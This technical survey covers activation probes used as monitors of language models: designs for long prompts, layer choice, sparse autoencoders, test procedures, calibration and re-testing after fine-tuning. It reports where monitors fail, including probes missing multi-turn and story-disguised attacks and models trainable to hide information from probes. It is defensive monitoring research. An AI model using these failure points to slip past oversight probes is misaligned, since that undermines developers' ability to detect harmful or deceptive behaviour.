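| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
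| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the attacks, as dilution would predict, although they write that it raises too many alarms. Designs based on a maximum do raise too many. One version of MultiMax with 20 scoring vectors caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts. Rolling windows work better, presumably because they average an isolated spike with its neighbours, while the other 900,000 tokens cannot dilute a passage that is harmful throughout.

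The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That suits a product in which attacks are rare, but a probe can miss 88% of long attacks and still score reasonably well. The separate columns are more useful for anyone who expects long inputs.

Training on long prompts worked as well as the new designs, but it cost 22 times as much because activations for a million tokens per example don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The new designs may be unnecessary where training and deployment texts are similar, since plain attention probes did well on public datasets of that kind.

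The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Choosing the best run of a given design usually cut the error by only about 0.3 percentage points, whereas replacing the linear probe that averages over tokens with the best design cut it from 6.4% to 2.5% in typical runs. They also had AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite and select programs, try about 2,500 designs, and it arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own. The leading designs were statistically indistinguishable, so the results support a family of probes rather than any one design.

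Disguised attacks remain a problem. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Flash, asked directly, missed 14% and 21%, respectively, but probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the researchers consulted Flash only for the roughly 8% of prompts with middling probe scores, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars are wide. The work contributed to the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but it covered only users' messages, not the model's responses.

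### Choosing a layer

Most developers fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. Choosing the layer on test data would inflate the reported accuracy. The choice of layer may matter less than its prominence in the literature suggests, since it made little difference to the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues.

Different concepts become readable at different depths. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pick the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most from one layer to the next. In Gemma 2 2B this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness, and in Llama 3.2 1B it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness. A steep rise doesn't necessarily mean the probe separates positive from negative examples well, since scores can also rise because activation vectors get longer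 with depth, so validation accuracy is a more direct guide for choosing a layer.

Henry has proposed a more elaborate account in two papers from May 2026, both of which he revised heavily in August. *The Concept Allocation Zone* measures how well the classes separate at layer ℓ with

S(ℓ) = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)),

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all coordinates. This is the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. It requires no training, but it ignores correlations. In the two-coordinate example S is 1.58, and it would still be 1.58 if the correlation were −0.8 instead of 0.8, although the best linear probe would then be 99% accurate instead of 87%. Henry acknowledges that layers with equal S can differ in how separable the classes are.

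S often has more than one peak when plotted against depth. The low points between peaks divide the network into "concept allocation zones", and a concept has 2.2 zones on average. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the main peak was at layer 13 for negation and layer 45 for credibility. The zones cover the whole network by construction, so finding that a layer belongs to one means little. The number of zones also depends on settings that nobody has checked against an independent standard.

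*Geometric Evolution Maps* tracks the difference-of-means direction through each zone. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the first and last layers of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Sampling noise probably explains only a small part of this, because the two halves of the data agreed closely in most models. But Henry measured that agreement at the peaks of S, where estimates are most stable, not at the zone's first layer. The average also depends on how finely the method divides the network, because the direction has less room to rotate in a narrow zone. A probe fitted at one layer may therefore fail at another, even if a new probe would work well there.

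He also proposed reading the concept just after its zone ends, once the direction has settled. To test this, he removed the concept's direction u from the activations, replacing h with h − (h·u)u, and measured how much separation remained at the final layer. Removing it just after each zone reduced separation more than removing it at the peaks in 341 of 493 model-concept pairs (69%). But when he compared the layer after each zone with another layer at a similar depth, removal after the zone had the larger effect in only 263 pairs (53%), which is no better than chance. An earlier version of this control had strongly favoured his method because it removed the direction at several layers in one condition and at one layer in the other. He has withdrawn the claim. Later layers still show an advantage, but part of it may arise because fewer layers are left to rebuild the concept before the measurement.

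The theory behind the zones also has little support. Henry published seven predictions before running the main analysis, and none was confirmed. The first version of the paper reported that concepts form in a similar order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. In the second version, the correlation is 0.05, although it rises to 0.43 if a concept's main zone is defined differently.

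Henry also wrote the companion paper that validates the method, and that paper takes its figures for this comparison from the same stored results, so it does not count as a replication. The models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the comparison of layers covers only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The testing is also somewhat circular, because the method finds zones using the difference between class averages and then tests them by removing that difference. The rotation seems well supported in these models, but the proposed rule for choosing a layer does not, and an ordinary sweep over layers is still the better method.

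### Combining layers

A probe can also combine information from all layers instead of using just one. In *Aggregate and Conquer*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) fit a nonlinear predictor at each layer and found the directions along which its output changed most. They then projected the activations onto those directions and trained a final predictor on the projections from all layers. They reported the best results at the time on seven benchmarks covering hallucination, harmfulness, toxicity and untruthful content.

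Reading every layer makes sense if information about a concept is spread over several depths, as the multiple peaks of S suggest, but it also gives a probe more chances to learn unintended cues. A linear probe on all 32 layers of a model with 4,096 coordinates per layer would have 131,072 weights, which is one reason to compress each layer first. Kramár and colleagues did not test their designs against probes that read every layer, so it isn't clear how much performance their probes lose by reading only one.

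### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called features, and one of them may already correspond to the concept. Two papers from early 2025 tested whether these features could replace or improve probes.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering many concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, simple supervised methods such as the difference of means did best, and autoencoder features were not competitive. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the supervised methods learned from labelled examples while the standard autoencoder method relied on existing descriptions of its features. Choosing the feature with labelled examples narrowed the gap considerably, which suggests that the descriptions were a large part of the problem. For steering, prompting beat every other method. A later reply by Arad,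 Mueller and Belinkov (2025), *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that selecting features by their effect on the model's output made them competitive for steering, but this doesn't alter the result for detection.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained logistic regression probes on the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between positive and negative examples. These probes sometimes beat ordinary ones on individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary probes and picking one from the pool using validation data gave no consistent improvement. Probes on features might be expected to do well with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text, because each feature is supposed to represent something meaningful.

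One possible reason is that a concept rarely matches a single feature. Henry reports that in Gemma 2 2B, the closest feature to each of 17 concept directions had a cosine similarity between 0.51 and 0.84. A general feature may also fail to fire where a more specific one does, a problem related to hierarchies among features.

Features may be more useful for finding out what a probe responds to. Palit and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that approximate the MLPs' output with a small number of features. They traced which features raised a probe's score and which influenced the model's next token. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the score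 at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing them did not change the truthfulness score. The toxicity result shows that a probe can detect information the model is not using for its next token, though the same information could still affect later tokens.

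## Deciding when a detector is good enough to use

Fitting a probe always produces a detector, even when the labels are wrong or the activations don't contain the concept. Someone then has to decide whether to use it. Graduation is that decision, and the developer makes it concept by concept, with tests and pass marks fixed in advance. For the flattery detector, the procedure might be:

1. Write down the definition of flattery, the tests and the pass mark for each test.
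2. Set the test data aside.
3. Train the probe, using separate validation data to choose the method, layer and token position.
4. Run the tests once.
5. Accept the detector if it passes. If it fails, retrain it and test it on new data, or drop the concept.

Developers have to set the cutoffs for a detector before testing it, because a developer who hoped for 95% and got 91% can usually think of a reason why 91% is enough. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) chose three cutoffs before the main experiment. A probe was worth studying if its AUROC was at least 0.75, a fall of 0.05 counted as a large drop, and a probe below 0.70 counted as unusable. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but Duan could not have picked them to suit the results.

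To keep the test data out of step 3, *Why2Speak* (2026) uses nested cross-validation. It splits the training data into parts, compares layers using only those parts, and leaves the evaluation data unused until the end.

### One pass mark or many

A single pass mark for all concepts is easy to automate, which matters to a project like HatCat that has thousands of concepts. It also stops a developer from lowering the mark for concepts that turn out to be hard to detect.

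But the same accuracy can be good for one concept and weak for another. In the Toronto data, a word count detected ambition with 87% accuracy, so 90% would be unimpressive for ambition but strong for a concept that a word count cannot detect at all. Scores also depend on the labels. GPT-4o's labels for democracy matched the human annotator's only 92% of the time, so a detector that agreed perfectly with the annotator would score about 92% against GPT-4o's labels. Misses also matter more for some concepts, since failing to detect a lie usually does more harm than failing to detect a reference to a mammal.

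Using the same pass mark for every concept would probably also eliminate detectors for abstract concepts first. Deception and threat severity were among the concepts on which Henry's simplest probes did worst. The remaining set might then include excellent detectors for animals but none for deception.

A reasonable compromise is to test the detectors for every concept in the same ways but set a separate pass mark for each concept. The developer can base each pass mark on the text-only baseline, the agreement between labellers and how harmful errors would be, as long as she sets it before training.

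### What 38 out of 40 shows

Suppose the pass mark is 95% and the flattery detector gets 38 of 40 test examples right. It passes, but its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples, could be well below 95%. The simplest textbook interval for a proportion runs from 88% to 102%, which is impossible at the top. The Wilson interval behaves better near 0% and 100%:

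( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p̂ is the observed proportion, n is the number of examples, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 38 out of 40, the interval is about 84% to 99%. For 380 out of 400, it is about 92% to 97%.

A detector with a true accuracy of 85% gets all 40 examples right with probability 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.2%. It gets exactly 39 right 1.1% of the time and exactly 38 right 3.6% of the time, so it passes, with at least 38 right, about 5% of the time. If the developer retrains it after each failure and tests it on 40 new examples, and retraining leaves its accuracy unchanged, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.951⁵, or about 22%.

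Retrying can be reasonable, because the test also rejects good detectors. A detector with a true accuracy of 95% passes only 68% of the time, and retraining on better data may help. But a pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. If half of all candidate detectors have a true accuracy of 95% and half have 85%, the weaker ones make up about 7% of those that pass on the first attempt, but 18% of those that pass within five. With no limit on attempts, every weak detector eventually passes, so a pass is almost no evidence that a detector is good.

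The developer can limit the number of attempts in advance and raise the pass mark to compensate. If the pass mark is 39 out of 40, the 85% detector has a 6% chance of passing within five attempts and the 95% detector has a 92% chance. But five attempts can use up 200 examples, and a single test on all 200 separates the two detectors better. With a pass mark of 182 out of 200, the 85% detector has about a 1% chance of passing and the 95% detector has about a 99% chance.

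These figures don't apply if the developer reuses the 40 test examples, because she will look at the mistakes, add similar texts to the training data, and end up fitting the detector to the test. The figures also assume that the examples are independent, so five paraphrases of one flattering reply should count as closer to one example than to five.

### Shuffled labels and selectivity

A detector can pass even a large test for the wrong reasons, so the developer also needs controls. The easiest is to shuffle the training labels and fit the probe again. Accuracy on new examples should then fall to chance, as it did for the Toronto probes. If it doesn't, information about the test examples has probably leaked into training.

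Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter version for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that *dog* might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. Grammar is no help with such a task, and a probe can learn it only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

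On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small nonlinear network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

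Concepts such as flattery belong to passages rather than words, so the control has to group examples by some other shared feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they had learned more than position. For flattery, the developer could shuffle labels within each topic.

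A probe can get a high control score without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74% accuracy on random tags for a type of probe that had looked highly selective in other tests. The paper notes that representations may contain the information needed to predict labels even when the labels are random. Activations that identify the current word already provide much of that information.

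A bigger problem is that selectivity does not detect unintended cues. A flattery probe that had learned the word *brilliant* would be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

### Text-only baselines, hard negatives and a second source

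A text-only baseline, such as a classifier based on word counts, learns from the same labels as the probe but uses only the text as input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this baseline and always guessing the more common label. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes with four baselines, including one that uses only surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and holds out whole groups of texts from the same source.

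How much a probe adds over a classifier that uses only the text varies widely. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier came within 0.01–0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03–0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat the text baseline only modestly before the model had reasoned about its decision, but by much more afterwards. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than the probe on the paper's evaluation data. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), text features caught at least 21.6 percentage points fewer of the unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed than probes on the classifier's internal state did.

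A probe that performs only as well as the text classifier may still raise useful alarms, but the developer might prefer the text classifier because it is cheaper and needs no access to activations.

The baseline is most informative on hard negatives, because there the wording alone is less useful for separating the classes. Wang and colleagues trained their probes for harmful requests with unrelated text as negatives. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, instead trained on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. He repeatedly held out a whole type of safe prompt, together with its unsafe counterparts, and tested the probe on those. He then trained probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which other researchers had built in a different way and which contains 1,319 benign prompts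 that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

| Detector | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught with XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
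| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |

With hard negatives in the training data, the probes beat the text baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, so they had probably learned to detect more than alarming words. But on OR-Bench, the margin for Llama was only 0.03. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms came mainly from benign prompts that sound dangerous. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, which may account for some of the errors.

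A developer who had tested only on XSTest could easily have accepted all four probes. Probes can do worse even on a second source that isn't very different from the first. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes trained on medical questions in textbook style lost 0.095 AUROC on average in three other styles.

### Causal tests

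Even a detector that passes all these tests may read information the model doesn't use. The developer can check this by removing the concept's direction from the activations (ablation) or by steering along it. If the output changes as expected, the direction has some influence on behavior. The developer should repeat the test with random directions and check that the output is still coherent, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

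In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features were the same in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered *true* or *false* every time.

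The gap was smaller in the researchers' robustness checks. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one run on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from *true* to *false* and only 4 from *false* to *true*.

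Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why a direction may have little effect. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of output tokens associated with it. For a small step along a direction v, the change in this probability is approximately

σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv).

Here J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the output tokens' scores, and r is 1 for tokens associated with the concept and 0 for the others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability p.

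The first factor, capacity, is small if later layers barely respond to movement along v. The second, responsiveness, depends on the context. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half but 0.03 when q is 0.001. For example, steering towards *terrier* has little effect in the middle of a tax form, where the word is very unlikely. The last factor, alignment, is positive if the step raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to other tokens and negative if it lowers them.

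Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered with difference-of-means directions in 16,000 passages and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed it. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. The best direction for a concept also varied by context, and in most of the models the best directions for two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

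Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes, which supports the geometric argument for steering with the plain difference. "Causal probes", which are restricted to directions with high capacity, improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, against 93.8% for ordinary probes, so ordinary probes use some information in directions that hardly affect the output. The method needs a list of tokens that express the concept, so it is harder to apply to something like deception by omission.

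A failed causal test is difficult to interpret because the model may not use the concept, or the developer may have chosen a context in which the intervention has no effect. Ablation can also damage more than the target concept. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing a concept's direction lowered a model's accuracy in a medical setting by 3.6 percentage points. In the same study, the probe's confidence in a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

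Detectors that developers will use to explain or steer a model should probably have to pass a causal test. A detector used only as an alarm doesn't need one if it passes the tests on hard negatives and new sources.

### Calibration

Suppose the flattery detector passes. Its raw scores may still be too extreme, especially if the probe has large weights. Platt scaling fits a small logistic regression to the detector's scores on labelled examples that it did not train on:

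p = sigmoid(a·s + c),

where s is the probe's sum before the sigmoid and the fit determines a and c. If a = 0.5 and c = −1, an activation with s = 3 has a raw score of 0.95 but a calibrated score of 0.62. The ranking of examples stays the same as long as a is positive, as it was in all 22 cases in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), which calibrated the confidence that models express in words.

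Isotonic regression requires only that the calibrated score never fall as the raw score rises, so the curve need not be a sigmoid. Suppose the developer sorts 50 calibration examples by score into five groups of ten, and the concept is present in 0, 3, 2, 6 and 9 examples, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. The third group has a lower proportion than the second, so the method pools the two and assigns both 5/20, or 25%. The calibrated scores are then 0%, 25%, 25%, 60% and 90%. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes an algorithm that does the same pooling but starts from single examples. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily. With only a few dozen calibration examples, Platt scaling is probably safer.

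Whichever method the developer uses, she needs to check the result on examples she hasn't already used. The medical study split its held-out textbook data in half, fitted both methods on one half and measured the remaining calibration error on the other.

### Thresholds and rare concepts

An alarm also needs a threshold. If scores are calibrated, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

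(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed detection and a false alarm are equally bad, the detector should fire when its estimated probability is above 0.5. If missing a lie is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it should fire above 1/51, or about 2%. The relative harm of the two errors can differ between concepts, which is one reason to set a separate threshold for each. Another is that uncalibrated scores from different probes are not on the same scale.

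A threshold can fail on new data even when the detector still ranks positive examples above negative ones fairly well. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench because those prompts received lower scores.

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, also depends on how often the concept occurs. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the tokens where a concept is present and raises false alarms on 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is about 99%. If the concept is present in only 1 of every 1,000 tokens, then 100 of every 100,000 tokens contain it, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 tokens, so its precision is 95 / (95 + 999), or about 9%. Any other detectors running on the same text would add their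 own false alarms.

Calibration also depends on how common the concept is. If the developer calibrated the detector on balanced data, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the concept is present. If only 1 in 1,000 examples contain the concept in deployment, those odds fall by a factor of 999, and the probability becomes about 2%. This assumes that positive examples look the same in both settings, and that negative examples do too.

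To raise precision to about 90% without missing more cases, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate to 0.01%. To be 95% confident that she had done so, she would need to test the detector on at least 30,000 negative examples without a false alarm, because a detector with exactly that rate would produce none about 5% of the time. Ordinary text is plentiful, though, and if the concept is rare enough, people only need to check the passages that the detector flags.

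Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty on balanced data and reported the share of positives caught at a 1% false alarm rate. This measure is a better guide than accuracy, though a 1% false alarm rate would still be far too high for a concept this rare. They also found that training on many negatives helps when positives are scarce. With 1 to 10 examples of spam, using 1,750 negatives instead of matching the number of positives raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. A developer whose detector fails for lack of positive examples could try adding negatives before dropping the concept.

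### When to test again

A detector that passes its tests on one version of a model may fail after the model is changed. Duan trained probes on two models, changed the models in 12 ways, and retested the probes without retraining them, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, concept, change, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, caused a large drop in AUROC in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, caused a large drop in 43–54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all changes, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. These percentages are less certain than they would be if the cases were independent, because many cases share a model and a dataset, and the same probes tended to fail under different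 kinds of fine-tuning.

Tsatsos found much smaller changes. He trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The two studies may not conflict, since Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of 8.1 points on XSTest after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on only 256 examples of refusals. Tsatsos also found that the angle of rotation did not predict how well a probe transferred, so it is safest to re-test after any fine-tuning, though a brief check is probably enough after quantization.

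The re-test should use the same false alarm rate as the deployed detector. Across all of Duan's changes, the median AUROC of the probes for high-stakes conversations fell by only 0.014, but the share of positives they caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

When a detector fails a re-test, the concept is usually still present in the activations. Duan recovered most of the lost performance by retraining probes on the updated models. Realigning the activations, without any new labels, repaired all 111 failures Duan tried it on.

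Model developers can train a model so that probes miss information its activations still carry. A developer should also re-test when the definition of the concept changes or when the detector has to handle a new kind of text, such as much longer prompts. If nobody has altered the detector, the developer can reuse the original test data, provided nobody has used them to make choices in the meantime. A retrained detector needs new test data, and the retraining counts as another attempt.

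## Checking whether the model's activations follow the hierarchy

Lexicographers chose to place *terrier* under *dog*, *mammal* and *animal* in WordNet. A language model learns from text, and nothing in its training forces its activations to follow the same tree. Detectors can still work if the activations don't follow it, because a developer fits each probe to its own labelled examples. The tree matters when detectors depend on one another. For example, a cascade runs the *dog* detector only on text where the *mammal* detector fires, so the *mammal* detector must respond to dogs, including breeds missing from its training data.

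### A right angle between *animal* and what *mammal* adds

The best-known evidence comes from the vectors that a model uses to choose its next token. Each token y has an output vector γ(y), and the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the activation after the last layer. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked what properties a vector for *animal* must have if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else.

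They first change coordinates:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄).

Here γ̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the output vectors across the whole vocabulary. This step, called whitening, removes the correlations between coordinates. It amounts to replacing the usual product u·v of two output vectors in the original coordinates with u·Σ⁻¹v, the same kind of correction LDA uses. Park and colleagues call this new product a causal inner product. Concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, should have vectors at right angles under this product.

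Adding a vector ℓ to the transformed activation multiplies the odds of *dog* against *cat* by exp(ℓ·g(dog) − ℓ·g(cat)). A vector for *animal* should leave these odds alone, so ℓ·g(y) has to be the same for dogs, cats and every other animal word. It also has to be the same for all the words that don't name animals, and a suitable choice of origin makes this second value zero. Park and colleagues then scale the vector so that

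ℓ_animal·g(y) = ‖ℓ_animal‖² if y names an animal, and 0 if it does not.

The relation between *animal* and *mammal* follows almost at once. Suppose that ℓ_mammal is the average of g(y) over all mammal words (the theorem itself does not need this assumption). Every mammal word is also an animal word, so ℓ_animal·ℓ_mammal = ‖ℓ_animal‖², and therefore

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vector for *mammal* is the vector for *animal* plus a vector perpendicular to it. The vector for *bird* has the same inner product with ℓ_animal, so ℓ_animal is also perpendicular to the difference between *bird* and *mammal*.

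### What this implies for parent and child detectors

If all animals were mammals or birds, two coordinates would be enough, with ℓ_animal = (2, 0), ℓ_mammal = (2, 2) and ℓ_bird = (2, −2). Each score in the table is the dot product of the word's vector and the detector's vector, divided by the squared length of the detector's vector so that a full member of the category scores 1.

| Word and its vector | *animal* | *mammal* | *bird* | *mammal* minus *animal* |
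|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sparrow (2, −2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| table (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vectors for *animal* and *mammal* are 45 degrees apart, so the two detectors overlap a good deal. In general, the cosine of the angle between a parent's vector and its child's is the parent's length divided by the child's, which here is ‖ℓ_animal‖ / ‖ℓ_mammal‖. The child's vector is never shorter than the parent's, and the more it adds to the parent's vector, the less the two detectors overlap.

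This overlap can cause false alarms. An activation at (2, 0) represents an animal of no particular kind, perhaps in a sentence about creatures in a forest. It scores 1 for *animal* but also 0.5 for both *mammal* and *bird*, so with a threshold of 0.4 both child detectors would fire. Removing the *animal* direction from the activations would also change the child detectors' scores. The vector for *dog* would become (0, 2), and its scores would fall from 1 to 0.5 for *mammal* and from 0 to −0.5 for *bird*, so the gap between them would stay at 1.

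The last column shows roughly what a probe might learn if its developer trained it only on mammals and other animals. That probe separates dogs from sparrows perfectly, but *table* falls halfway between them. Its score means little until another detector has classified the text as being about an animal.

To test for the right angle using two probes, a developer has to rescale their weight vectors before subtracting them, because each vector's length depends on the regularisation and on how cleanly the classes separate. She also has to use the whitened product, since two vectors can be perpendicular under one product and not under another. Even then, the theorem applies to the model's last activation and its output vectors, whereas most detectors read a middle layer.

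### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree. For each set, the researchers collected all the words at or below it in the tree. They kept the 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets for which at least 50 of these words were in the model's vocabulary. They then used a variant of LDA to estimate a vector for each set from only some of its words.

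If the vectors exist as the theory describes, words in a set should score 1, including words the researchers held out of the estimate, and random words should score 0. Average scores were close to these values for most of the noun sets. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words no longer scored near 1. Each parent's vector in the tree was generally close to perpendicular to the difference between its vector and its child's. Results on Llama 3 8B were largely the same.

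*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for languages. In several models, the vectors for individual Germanic languages form a shape approximately perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family. This result uses the same inner product as the result for animals, so it needs the same controls.

### Bleggs, rubes and other nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these findings show almost nothing about the model. Park and colleagues' code produced similar plots for five made-up categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated objects. It also produced similar plots for animals after the model's output vectors were replaced with random ones.

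Their explanation starts with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular to one another. Now call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and call *a* a "lant". Park and colleagues' right angles appear even though the categories mean nothing. (The post uses the sum of the three token vectors for *blegg*, which doesn't work, because the product of ℓ_blegg with ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg is then 1 − 3 = −2. With the average, it is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.)

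Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. According to the post, we should therefore expect vectors to be nearly perpendicular by default.

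However, high dimension alone does not explain the result. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, equally long and perpendicular, the difference (child minus parent) would be at 135 degrees to the parent, a cosine of −0.71. In a reply to the critique, Park reports a similar baseline, in which each child gets a random parent, and the cosines were not zero.

The bleggs have a right angle because the parent's vector is an average that includes the child's own tokens. Park agrees that this overlap matters. With shuffled output vectors, a child set might contain *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, while its parent contains those three words plus *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. The right angle still appears, so the original test could not distinguish a real hierarchy from arbitrary nested sets.

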